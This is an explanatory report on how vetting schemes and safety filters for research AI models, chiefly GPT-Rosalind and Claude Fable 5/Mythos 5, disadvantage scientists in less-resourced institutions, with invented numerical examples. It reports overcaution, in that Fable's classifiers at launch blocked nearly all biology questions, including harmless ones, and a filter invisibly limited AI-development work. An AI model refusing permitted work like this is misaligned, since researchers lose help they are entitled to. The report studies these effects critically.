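# How restrictions on research-capable AI affect scientists in less-resourced institutions and countries

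## What is restricted, who is affected and how inequality is measured

An access restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that limits, for safety or security reasons, who may use an AI model or which of its abilities they may use. Such rules now apply to several models that companies promote for scientific work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, reserve some of their models' strongest biology abilities for organisations they have approved. Other rules exclude whole countries. These restrictions are meant to keep dangerous help from people who would misuse it, but they may also concentrate AI-assisted research in wealthy, well-connected institutions and favoured countries.

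The United Nations warned in July 2026 that the rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). That warning concerns uneven adoption, which has many causes besides access rules, including poor internet connections. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) reports that 4G mobile networks cover only 56% of people in low-income countries, compared with 93% worldwide. The claim about restrictions is narrower, that the rules themselves widen a gap that would exist anyway.

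### Why developers and governments restrict research models

A virologist developing a long-lasting vaccine has to work out which mutations would let a virus evade the immune system, and someone developing a weapon would look for the same mutations. Scientists call legitimate research "dual-use" when its methods or results could also cause harm. The problem is worse with an AI model that is good at research in general, because reading the literature, planning an experiment and working out why it failed are useful skills whatever the experiment is for.

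OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* tells applicants that the company wants to know more about an organisation and its plans before granting access, because the abilities that speed up drug development and preparation for epidemics could also help someone do biological harm. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page of a restricted model, extends the argument to computer security, where a person who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or use it to break in.

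It is less clear how much a weapons maker would gain. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic judged an earlier version, Mythos 5, unable to replace human expertise in developing chemical or biological weapons. But the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to develop them. So the restriction is a precaution against a harm of unknown size. Governments also want to keep a strategic technology from rival states, a motive that has little to do with what any individual scientist might do.

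### Vetting, blocked topics, excluded countries and withheld weights

Restrictions take four forms, and they differ a good deal in whom they hit.

Vetting means checking a person's or organisation's identity, purpose and safeguards before granting access. The companies call their vetting schemes trusted access. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a biology model, only for approved organisations that do legitimate life-science research, work to improve human health and maintain strong security and governance controls. The early customers named included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna.

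Topic blocking restricts requests by subject, regardless of who makes them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026 with filters that looked for risky requests and sent them to a weaker model, an arrangement known as fallback. Even after Anthropic narrowed the filters, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* conceded that this meant the model was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic says the filters have to be broad because bad actors disguise dangerous requests as ordinary research. As a result, the filters also block some low-risk questions, as The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* noted.

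Access to an AI model can depend on a scientist's country in three ways. AI companies publish lists of supported countries, where they offer their services. Governments may impose export controls, which are laws that require their permission before anyone supplies a technology to foreign countries or persons. The terms of a vetting scheme can also restrict access by country. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the model's academic plan is open only to labs at US universities.

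Finally, a developer can keep control over every use of a model by withholding its weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot then take it back or watch what people do with it. The same reasoning applies to the data used to train models, and Axios also reported that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data.

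A topic block without exceptions restricts a Harvard professor and a lecturer in Kampala equally. Exemptions make such a rule more useful to science, but they also make access unequal, because the company lifts the block only for users it chooses. Anthropic made such exemptions with Mythos 5, which its *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards removed in some areas, at first for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

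### Who counts as less-resourced

Less-resourced scientists are researchers whose institution or country has little money, computing power, administrative support or international standing. Many work in poor countries, but a chemist at a small teaching college in Ohio may also qualify. Although she lives in a supported country and could probably afford a subscription, she may lack a lawyer to read an enterprise contract, a biosafety officer to name on an application, or staff responsible for finding access schemes.

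Lack of money is only part of the problem in poorer countries too. The Tony Blair Institute's *Building Scientific Sovereignty* (2025), an analysis of research systems in 129 countries, found that spending is less closely linked to scientific impact in the least developed systems, where governance and the quality of institutions become decisive. It lists procurement, visas and access to facilities among the chokepoints. If a company requires applicants to show evidence of strong governance, many of these institutions will have little to show, so its vetting can favor wealthier applicants even if it intends no bias.

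Restrictions can also exclude scientists who are not poorly resourced. China spent an estimated $786 billion on research and development in 2024, slightly more than the United States, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's *End of Year Edition* (2025). A rule against such a country would favour some nations over others, but not the rich over the poor, because it would affect many scientists who have excellent laboratories.

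### The gap that exists without any restriction

UNESCO's statistics institute supplied the research figures in the UN report. They are for 2023.

| Region | Researchers per million people | Research spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | 4,864 | about 1.80% |
| Europe and Northern America | 4,358 | 2.55% |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 2,100 | 2.42% |
| World | 1,486 | 1.92% |
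| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 1,200 | 1.08% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 668 | 0.57% |
| Central and Southern Asia | 353 | 0.55% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 88 | about 0.38% |

Europe and Northern America have about fifty times as many researchers per head as Sub-Saharan Africa. The gap in money spent on research is larger than the spending column suggests, because Sub-Saharan Africa spends a smaller share of a much smaller income. The UN's group of least developed countries spends about 0.27% of GDP on research.

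*End of Year Edition* (Bonaglia, Rivera León and Wunsch-Vincent, 2024), an earlier instalment of the WIPO series, provides the best recent estimates of research spending by income group. High-income countries accounted for 63% of world research spending in 2023, China for 26%, the other upper-middle-income countries for 6% and lower-middle-income countries for 5%. Low-income countries had a negligible share.

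Counts of researchers by income group are less reliable. *Unleashing the world's full potential* (Kraus, 2026), written for the campaign group ONE, gives 176 researchers per million people in low-income countries, twice the UNESCO figure for Sub-Saharan Africa. The two figures cover different groups of countries, and many poor countries rarely survey their researchers, so a discrepancy of that size is not very surprising. The gap between rich and poor countries is wider in medicine. WHO's *Health researchers (in full-time equivalent) per million inhabitants, by income group* (2025) gives 400 per million in high-income countries and 7 in low-income ones. That comparison covers only 83 countries, and its UNESCO data date from 2021 or earlier.

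All these numbers deserve some caution. The UNESCO indicator, as Our World in Data explains, counts full-time equivalents, includes master's and doctoral students who do research, and depends on national surveys that differ in method and coverage. Where WIPO has no new data for a country, it reuses the last known ratio of research spending to GDP. National averages also hide less-resourced institutions in rich countries, such as the college in Ohio. Still, no plausible correction would reduce the gap from fiftyfold to fivefold.

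The gap also changes over time. China's share of world research spending was 4% in 2000. Anyone comparing how research is distributed before and after an AI restriction will have to separate its effect from shifts of that size.

### Four premises

The claim that restrictions concentrate research in rich institutions and favoured countries is really four claims, and it needs all of them.

1. The restricted model is worth having: scientists who use it get more or better research done than they otherwise would.
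2. Restrictions shut out less-resourced scientists more often than others.
3. The substitutes open to those scientists are inadequate.
4. The result is worse than what would have happened under a realistic alternative.

How much a scientist gains from access to a model depends partly on her other resources. A lab with no reagents cannot test the hypotheses a model suggests, so a less-resourced scientist might gain less than a well-resourced one. But she might gain more if the model substitutes for colleagues and technicians she does not have. The Tony Blair Institute leans toward the more hopeful view, arguing that general-purpose tools such as AI can lower the cost of building local research capacity. Whether less-resourced scientists gain more or less probably varies by field.

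Measuring exclusion requires the rate of access per researcher or, better still, the number of applications and refusals, broken down by country and type of institution. A company's list of approved organisations can mislead, because Africa has so few researchers that even a fair lottery among the world's scientists could produce a short list with no African organisations.

A blocked scientist can still use the fallback answer, last year's model and open-weight models. If these substitutes are nearly as good as the best model, being excluded from it is mostly an irritation. The fourth premise causes the most confusion, which is easiest to explain with numbers.

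### An invented example

The numbers that follow are made up. They describe no actual scheme and serve only to show how the arithmetic works.

This example compares two groups of scientists, one better-resourced and one less-resourced. A scientist must clear four hurdles in order to use a restricted model. The table shows the chance of clearing each hurdle for those who have cleared the earlier ones.

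| Hurdle | Better-resourced | Less-resourced |
|---|---|---|
| The company supports the country | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| The institution qualifies | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The scientist applies | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The company approves the application | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Access (the product) | 36% | 3.4% |

The better-resourced group's advantage is less than twofold at three of the four hurdles and fourfold at the other. Multiplied together, these advantages produce an elevenfold difference in access. The scheme would seem fairly even-handed if judged only by its approval rates, 90% against 70%.

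Based on the table, access for the less-resourced group would rise only from 3.4% to 4.2% if the company supported every country, but it would rise to 13.4% if the group's institutions qualified as often as the others do.

Suppose the model raises each user's research output by half, and the groups start with outputs of 100 and 10. With 36% of its members using the model, the better-resourced group's output rises by 18% (half of 36%), to 118. The less-resourced group's output rises by 1.7%, to 10.2. If everyone had the model, the groups would reach 150 and 15.

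The relative gap is the ratio between the two groups' outputs. The absolute loss is the research that a group would have done with unrestricted access but does not do. In the example, the restriction widens the relative gap from 10 to 11.6. The better-resourced group loses 32 units and the other loses 4.8, so well-funded scientists would have done most of the missing research. But the less-resourced group loses a larger share of what it could have produced, 32% compared with 21%.

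An elevenfold difference in access has widened the gap in output by only 16%. If *r* is the fraction by which the model raises a user's output, and *a* and *b* are the shares of the two groups that have access, the relative gap grows by the factor (1 + *ra*) / (1 + *rb*). This factor cannot exceed 1 + *r*, which it reaches when everyone in one group has the model and nobody in the other does. A model that raises output by half could therefore turn a gap of 10 into 15 at most. One that made its users five times as productive would turn a gap of 10 into 21.5 at the same access rates that produced the 16% increase. The effect of unequal access therefore depends heavily on how much the model raises output, and anyone who expects AI to transform research has more reason to worry about who gets it.

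The formula sets the gain for scientists without access at zero, which is too pessimistic. Here are the outcomes under several arrangements, including one in which all of these scientists use a substitute that raises output by 30%.

| Arrangement | Better-resourced | Less-resourced | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets the model | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Restricted release | 118 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
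| Restricted release, institutions qualify equally often | 118 | 10.7 | 11.1 |
| Restricted release, with the substitute | 137 | 13.1 | 10.5 |
| Everyone gets the model | 150 | 15 | 10 |

Whether the restricted release harmed the less-resourced group depends on the comparison. The group's output is 4.8 units lower than under a release to everyone, but very slightly higher than under no release at all. Compared with no release, nobody has lost anything, although the gap between the groups has widened from 10 to 11.6. Critics of a restriction tend to compare it with a release to everyone (the bottom row), while defenders tend to compare it with no release (the top row), because a developer who thought the unrestricted model too dangerous would not have released it to everyone. The output figures also leave out any harm a full release might do. A fair comparison is more often with something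 in between, such as the same vetting with easier terms for small institutions.

### The levelling-down objection and a reply

If a wider gap is bad in itself, the company could improve matters in at least one respect by withdrawing the model from everyone. Output would fall back to 100 and 10, the gap would return to 10, and no scientist would be better off. Philosophers use this argument, which Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection, against the view that equality matters for its own sake. Many people persuaded by it hold instead that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. On that view, the harm is the loss of the 4.8 units of research that the less-resourced group never did, and of whatever they would have been worth to people who needed them, rather than the rise in the gap from 10 to 11.6.

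The objection is strongest where one person's gain leaves everyone else as they were, which is only partly true of science. A new malaria drug helps patients wherever it is discovered, but credit goes to whoever publishes first, and funders have limited money. Suppose that in the example a funder divides a fixed budget in proportion to output. Before the model existed, the less-resourced group received 10 parts in 110, or 9.1%. After the restricted release it receives 7.9%. Its output has risen a little, but its income has fallen by an eighth, only because its competitors' output rose faster. With less income it can do less the next year, so in this situation a restricted release can leave the group worse off than no release at all.

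Who does the research may also affect which questions get studied. Fewer than 0.5% of health products are for the neglected tropical diseases on the World Health Organization's list, according to WHO's *Global Observatory on Health R&D*. If scientists tend to study the problems around them, extra output in Boston does not fully replace missing output in Kampala, even when the total is larger.

The reply about competition applies only where the two groups pursue the same discoveries or the same money. The poorest countries hardly compete for the money. The WHO observatory finds that major international funders of health research gave 0.2% of their grants to low-income countries, so faster rivals could take little from them. Competition would more likely hurt laboratories in middle-income countries and small universities in rich ones, which do compete with the leading institutions for grants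 and for places in the same journals.

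## GPT-Rosalind, a biology model for approved organisations

GPT-Rosalind is a family of AI models that OpenAI built for life sciences research and offers only to organisations it has approved. Scientists can use the models to review literature, analyse genetic data, compare candidate drugs and work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI considers them most valuable early in a project, when a team is forming hypotheses and choosing a biological target for a drug. This work needs little equipment, so it might suit a poorly equipped laboratory well.

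### From US companies to organisations abroad

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026, at first only for qualified US customers with an Enterprise contract, the kind it sells to large organisations. Besides Amgen and Moderna, the first users named in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) included the Allen Institute, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, and Thermo Fisher, which makes laboratory equipment. The launch was clearly not aimed at small laboratories, since OpenAI also offered help from McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain in fitting the model into a customer's systems.

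Six weeks later, on 29 May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a programme that sponsors access for teams building defences against epidemics and biological attacks. OpenAI also gave access to selected public-health and biodefence agencies of the United States and its allies.

In June OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations in other countries and named the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk as a customer. The announcement, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, also offered qualified organisations without an Enterprise account a workspace that OpenAI manages. The research preview ended on 11 September, and published prices took effect on 5 October.

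Academic labs had to wait until 15 October for their own scheme. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced the Rosalind Academic Plan, which gives sponsored access to eligible labs at US universities only. Within six months, OpenAI had lifted the country limit for paying organisations and set a new one for the academic labs it sponsors. It released GPT-6 Rosalind, the newest model, on 30 October. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published the same day, documents the model's safety tests.

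### Discovery, Research and the academic plan

OpenAI places each approved organisation in one of two tiers, Discovery or Research, based on its application. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data, writing scientific code and planning experiments. Its users get the older 5.5 model with safeguards specific to that tier. Research is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work, and moving to it from Discovery requires another review. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, presumably because it has checked them less thoroughly.

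OpenAI has given the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind, to only a limited set of the organisations with Research approval. In Enterprise workspaces, the model is off by default for the first two weeks, until an administrator turns it on.

Under the Academic Plan, the principal investigator (the scientist who heads the lab) or a designated lead applies, and the lab gets its seats free. Approval covers only that lab, not the whole university. If the university already has an Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, the lab has to request access through that agreement, which could be slower if the central IT office has other priorities.

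The plan lacks API access and automatic cover under OpenAI's enterprise privacy and security arrangements, both of which are available to institutional customers. Without the API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model, a lab cannot build GPT-Rosalind into its own programs, for example to check every new batch of sequences overnight. The enterprise arrangements include the agreements that US hospitals need before an outside company may handle patient records. A plant biologist can do without these, but a cancer lab with patient data would have to settle the matter with its university first.

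OpenAI also bars approved organisations from sharing credentials or opening their access to outside users. This matters because scientists without an expensive instrument often use a collaborator's. A US lab can run an analysis with GPT-Rosalind and send the results to a partner in Uganda, but it cannot lend the partner its login.

### Two invented applicants

Suppose two labs applied in November 2026. One is a genetics lab at a US university that has no Enterprise agreement. The other is a public-health lab in a lower-income country where OpenAI offers its services, and it tests samples during outbreaks.

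The head of the US lab applies through the Academic Plan. The public-health laboratory can't, so it needs an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI. A university lab in the same city would need one too. Applying is therefore harder from abroad, even before either applicant answers any questions about safety.

Someone with authority to represent the organisation must then apply. At the university, the head of the lab can do this. A public-health laboratory often belongs to a health ministry, and its scientists may need a signature from an official who has never heard of GPT-Rosalind.

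The public-health laboratory would probably find it easier to show that its purpose qualifies. OpenAI requires legitimate research with a clear public benefit, and the July version of its application form, OpenAI's *Request access*, gives better public health as an example. The genetics lab could cite biomedical science, another of the examples, but if it studied the flowering of weeds, it would have to explain how the work benefits the public. However, the US lab may not face exactly these criteria, because the Academic Plan has its own eligibility rules.

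OpenAI's governance requirements favour the university. It wants clear processes for reporting misconduct and complying with rules, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. Any US university that takes federal money for health research must already have a misconduct procedure, and its compliance office can put the rest in writing. The public-health laboratory may well be stricter about biosafety than the genetics lab, because it handles dangerous samples, and it may have a biosafety officer to name. It is less likely to have a written policy on misuse by insiders, perhaps because nobody has asked for one.

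OpenAI uses "enterprise-grade" security to mean, among other things, that an organisation gives access only to people with an approved need, limits their permissions to what they need, removes access promptly and protects accounts from intruders. A university's IT department does most of this for every lab on campus. In a small public laboratory, one technician may do the same work, and colleagues who share a computer may also share a password.

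The identity check is about equally hard for a genetics department and a ministry laboratory. The person who submits the form shows a government ID and gives basic business information. The department has no business registration of its own, and the laboratory may not have one either.

After OpenAI finishes its reviews, a verified owner or administrator of the organisation must accept the terms, acknowledge the prices and authorise activation. The US lab gets its seats free, but the public-health laboratory has to find the money, probably in a foreign currency, for as long as it wants to keep the model.

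Only some of these differences relate to safety. A laboratory that cannot tell who is using its account might not notice a thief using the model, so the governance and security rules address a real risk, even though they are harder for poor applicants to meet. The price and the US-only rule for free academic access do not reduce that risk. OpenAI sells the model to eligible organisations worldwide, so it evidently believes it can vet foreign applicants. It may have started free access with US labs because they are easier to verify, or because sponsoring access costs money. The original US-only rule lasted about two months, so the one for free academic access may be temporary too.

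### The managed workspace and the biodefence programme

The managed workspace that OpenAI offered in June removes one obstacle, the need for an Enterprise account, and might also spare a small laboratory some technical work. But OpenAI kept its three requirements (beneficial use, governance and security), so a laboratory with no written controls would still have to produce them. The November access instructions mention Enterprise and Business agreements but not a managed workspace, so it is unclear whether new applicants can still get one.

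Rosalind Biodefense could do much more for the public-health laboratory. OpenAI accepts qualified applicants from anywhere in the world. On its application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, it invites applications from academic, non-profit and government-affiliated teams and from small and medium-sized companies, and promises free use of the API. A successful applicant in a lower-income country would get free API use, which the US lab in the Academic Plan does not have.

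However, this is more like applying for a grant than opening an account. Applicants describe their team, project and budget and how they will make their results available, and many of the form's questions allow answers of up to 2,500 characters. Several questions cover biosecurity, access controls and the organisation's readiness, so applicants face the governance hurdle here too. OpenAI says it receives too many applications to give detailed feedback on those it does not approve, though applicants may revise and try again. Institutions with professional grant writers will find this process easier.

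The project also has to suit the programme. OpenAI wants to support practical defences, such as tools for early detection or epidemic modelling. A laboratory that proposes software to spot unusual clusters of cases would probably fit. One that only wants help with its ordinary work, such as reading papers and interpreting sequences, may have to present that work as if it were a product.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which develops vaccines against epidemic diseases, were among the first organisations in the programme or its government branch. CEPI's work includes the Ebola outbreak that was under way in May. People in poor countries could benefit a great deal from getting a vaccine sooner, even if no scientist there had used the model. The biodefence programme can remove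 or even reverse the price difference for the invented laboratory if its project fits, but neither scheme does much about the paperwork.

### What approved scientists gain over everyone else

Scientists without approval can still use OpenAI's general models, so what they lose depends on how much better GPT-Rosalind is. In June, OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind with its general models on its own tests. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and answers that use fewer tokens are generally cheaper.

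| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Turning molecules into useful drugs | 25.1% | 27.5% | 7.2% |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genetic and other biological data | 20.4% | 21.6% | 31% |
| LabWorkBench | How changes to a laboratory procedure affect its result | 55.8% | 63.2% | 5.3% |

GPT-Rosalind's gains are modest. It scores about 13% higher on the laboratory test, 10% higher in medicinal chemistry and 6% higher in genetics. Both models still fail on nearly three quarters or more of the material in the first two tests in the table.

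OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*, gives a more impressive number for GeneBench, a 53.7% increase in "performance per token". It doesn't name the comparison model, but the June figures give almost the same result. A 5.9% higher score from 31% fewer tokens is about 53% more per token. Nearly all of that gain comes from using fewer tokens, which lowers the cost. Cheaper answers are useful to a laboratory with a small budget, but they are not the same as answers that no other model could give.

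The April comparison, with the older GPT-5.4, was mixed. GPT-Rosalind did better on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a public test of research tasks such as searching databases and designing protocols, most notably on designing the DNA and enzymes for a cloning experiment. OpenAI also tested the model on unpublished RNA sequences with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. The best of the model's ten submissions beat more than 95% of earlier scores by human experts at predicting what a sequence does, and about 84% at generating new sequences. OpenAI gave no score for a general model on the same task, so these results don't show what scientists lose by being excluded.

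Suppose, generously, that a score 13% higher meant 13% more research. If every better-resourced lab had GPT-Rosalind and every less-resourced one had GPT-5.5, the relative gap between them would grow by 13%, from 10 to 11.3 in the earlier example. The true effect could be larger, because tests do not capture everything that matters in a laboratory, and GPT-6 Rosalind may have a bigger lead than its predecessor. But on OpenAI's own numbers, losing access to GPT-Rosalind would set a scientist back much less than losing access to AI altogether.

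OpenAI also gives away some of the tools that make the model useful. Its Life Sciences Research plugin works with Codex, the company's coding agent, and connects a model to more than 50 databases and scientific tools. Any user can install it and run it with a general model. A second plugin, for analysing sequencing data, is also open to all users. Rosalind Workbench, a research environment with viewers for sequences and molecular structures, doesn't require GPT-Rosalind approval either. It dates from 28 August, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 024*. The invented public-health laboratory could use all of these while its application was pending.

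### Blocked questions in the general models

The test scores do not cover requests that a general model will not answer fully. OpenAI's standard safeguards limit detail on dual-use biology, and the company acknowledged in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that they "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. Under that programme, OpenAI permitted more detailed answers, but only for select institutions that already had a service agreement. These institutions had to request an application through their account representative, and a laboratory that has never been a customer does not have one.

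There is now also an application form for the general models, called Trusted Access for Biology Research. The approved uses are broad and include clinical and public-health work, vaccine development and supervised education. The conditions are similar to those for GPT-Rosalind. An organisation needs misconduct policies, a named person who watches for insider threats, and controls such as periodic access reviews and separation of duties. Separation of duties means that no one person holds all the sensitive powers, which is awkward to arrange in a laboratory of four people.

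The contract adds some legal risk. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access, and must cover the company's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to such an indemnity are exempt from it, which would help some public-health laboratories. Small private institutes are not exempt, and may not have a lawyer to assess this liability.

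A scientist who is denied GPT-Rosalind because of weak paperwork is therefore likely to have trouble with Trusted Access as well. The harm depends on the field. Someone who studies crop yields may never have a request blocked and would lose only the few points in the table, while a virologist could lose help with the questions her work depends on. Public-health laboratories in poor countries do a lot of work on infectious disease, so they are probably among those that refusal harms most.

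### Who decides, and who has been approved

Nine days after the launch, the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani campaign group, questioned who gets to define a "legitimate" user and how researchers outside Western institutions would fare. Its short item, *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), relies on unnamed experts. At that point only organisations in the United States could apply, a restriction OpenAI dealt with in June.

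OpenAI sets the criteria for access to GPT-Rosalind and judges the applications. The terms for its general models also let it suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. A rejected applicant to GPT-Rosalind can follow the instructions in the decision notice or apply again, but OpenAI mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company. The Digital Rights Foundation has reported calls for stronger government oversight. This would give someone outside OpenAI a say, but US regulators might not be any more concerned than OpenAI about scientists in countries such as Pakistan.

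OpenAI vets organisations mainly to prevent misuse. It has treated some of its models as highly capable in biology since July 2025, and its safety tests of GPT-6 Rosalind cover troubleshooting in virology and how coronaviruses enter cells. Because such skills are dual-use, a filter based only on the question cannot easily distinguish a good purpose from a bad one, so checking the organisation is reasonable. But the checks measure how well an institution documents its controls, which is only weak evidence of what its scientists intend.

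OpenAI's stated aims are hard to reconcile. In April it wanted GPT-Rosalind to reach the scientists and organisations "best positioned to advance human health", which on a natural reading favours those who already have good laboratories. In July it wrote in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that the benefits of the most advanced AI should not be concentrated in "a few companies and well-resourced labs". It announced a free scheme there and expanded it in November to as many as 200,000 researchers worldwide, as described in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, but the scheme provides general models, not GPT-Rosalind.

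OpenAI's third argument, which favours public-health laboratories, is that advanced AI should give an advantage to the people who detect and stop biological threats. Many of them work in places with few resources. If a laboratory in a poor country contains an outbreak early, other countries may never have to deal with it. By this argument, OpenAI has good reason to help such applicants write their security policies instead of only judging them.

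It is hard to tell how these aims work out in practice, because OpenAI's announcements and access rules include no figures for applications, approvals or refusals by country or type of institution. In its April, May and June announcements, OpenAI names eight organisations that were using the model or were about to: Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute, Thermo Fisher, Lawrence Livermore, the Johns Hopkins laboratory, CEPI and Novo Nordisk. Six are American, while CEPI is headquartered in Norway and Novo Nordisk in Denmark.

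Africa has so few researchers that the lack of an African name proves little. The absence of Asian and Latin American names is more striking. By UNESCO's figures, Europe and Northern America have less than half of the world's researchers, so eight organisations picked at random in proportion to their researchers would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of all coming from there. But the named organisations are not a random sample, because only US organisations could apply at first and companies like to announce famous customers. The names are consistent with the suspicion that GPT-Rosalind has gone mostly to well-resourced institutions in rich countries, but it is impossible to tell from them whether a laboratory elsewhere that applied would have been less likely to get in.

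## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with two levels of access

Anthropic released a single model under two names on 9 June 2026, whereas OpenAI built a separate model for the biologists it approves. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone and can fall back to a weaker model, while Claude Mythos 5 is for approved users. Anthropic removes only the filters that interfere with an approved user's work, so a biologist using Mythos 5 is still subject to the filters on hacking.

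Both versions launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so approved scientists pay nothing extra to use the model without the filters. Fable has been on general sale since June, apart from a withdrawal after a US government order, as DW reported.

### How a question reaches the weaker model

Smaller AI systems called classifiers check every request to Fable. Anthropic trains them on examples based on written rules that separate permitted questions from restricted ones. When a classifier flags a question about biology or chemistry, a model from Anthropic's Opus line answers it instead (Opus 4.8 at launch, Opus 5 by August). The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back.

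According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check the user's question and everything else that Fable reads, including attached files and web search results. A public-health officer who uploads an outbreak report and asks for a table of cases by district could trigger a block because of a paragraph someone else wrote about the virus.

A scientist may also have to pay for a blocked request. Where Anthropic bills by the token, it charges for requests that the biology filter stops, even if Fable has not begun to answer, and it charges separately for the answer from Opus. Anthropic says this discourages organised attacks on the filters. At the launch price, a blocked request containing a 30,000-token paper would cost 30 cents, so the charge matters only to a lab that sends thousands of such requests.

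Labs that connect their own software to Fable must set up the fallback themselves, which is a small job for a lab with a programmer. If they don't, a blocked request ends without an answer. The fallback is also a scientific nuisance, because two models may do different parts of the same analysis. IntuitionLabs (2026), a company that writes about AI for drug makers, advises researchers to record which model answered and to repeat important analyses.

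Some of the anger at the launch concerned a different filter, which invisibly limited work on building AI models, according to the launch terms quoted by Willison (2026). pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes researchers' objections to invisible downgrades and quotes a former Anthropic scientist, Behnam Neyshabur, who complained about the effect on people developing AI for cancer. Biologists could always see when Fable had handed over their questions, and Anthropic soon agreed to make the limits on AI development visible too.

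### How often the filters intervene

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved any fallback. That figure covers all filters and all users, including programmers who never ask about biology, so the rate for biologists could be much higher. If 2% of sessions concerned biology, for example, a fallback in every one of them would add only two percentage points to the overall rate.

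Anthropic later acknowledged that it had launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones about symptoms and laboratory results. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the blocking became a running joke. One user remarked that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Other users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

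In August Anthropic rewrote the rules, asked experts to comment on them and retrained the classifier. In its tests, Fable handed over about 85% fewer biology questions after these changes. Patients, students and doctors benefited most. The filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design.

A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gave the same 85% figure as the reduction for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. It added that Fable would still send life sciences research and development to Opus. A working virologist may therefore have noticed very little change in August.

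### Why Anthropic blocks so much

Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 could give a weapons maker "significant uplift", meaning abilities the person could not find elsewhere. Its evidence includes a test on the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did this better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for it. Gene therapists need this skill, but Anthropic worries that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

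Anthropic is partly concerned about well-funded attackers, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes. In September 2026 it reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026; Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026).

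Five cases are weak evidence of how common such misuse is, and research that could support a weapon may have had another purpose. But those users were also scientists, which weakens the case for the most obvious reform, lifting the filters for anyone with a degree and a university post.

Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly, and the research needed for a narrower filter would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. Releasing it in June left biologists no worse off than a delay would have, because they could go on using Opus, and it gave people in other fields a better model. This defence gets weaker with time, though. Fable still had biology filters when version 5.2 came out in November, five months after the launch.

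### What a blocked biologist loses

How much users lose in a fallback depends on how much less capable Opus is than Fable. Anthropic has published scores for successive versions on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests how well a model carries out scientific research tasks by itself. Anthropic ran the test with the filters on, so Opus did some of the biology that counts towards Fable's score.

| Models compared | Fable | Opus |
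|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Opus 5 | 24.7% | 29.0% |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 (September) | 52.6% | 29.0% |
| Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (November) | 74.6% | 58.7% |

On this test, a scientist who had to use Opus 5 in August was at no disadvantage. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5, but the difference was within the margin of error. In September, the model available to her was 24 points behind Fable. By November, Opus 5.5 scored higher than September's Fable but 16 points below the newest one.

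Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, less than a point above Fable 5.2, so the filters lower performance very little for science as a whole. The average is again misleading for a virologist whose questions nearly all trigger the filter. Her real choice is between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and Mythos scored 28% higher. If that meant 28% more research, and every better-resourced virology lab had Mythos while every less-resourced one had Opus, a tenfold gap in research output would become a 12.8-fold gap. By comparison, GPT-Rosalind's best lead over OpenAI's general model was 13%.

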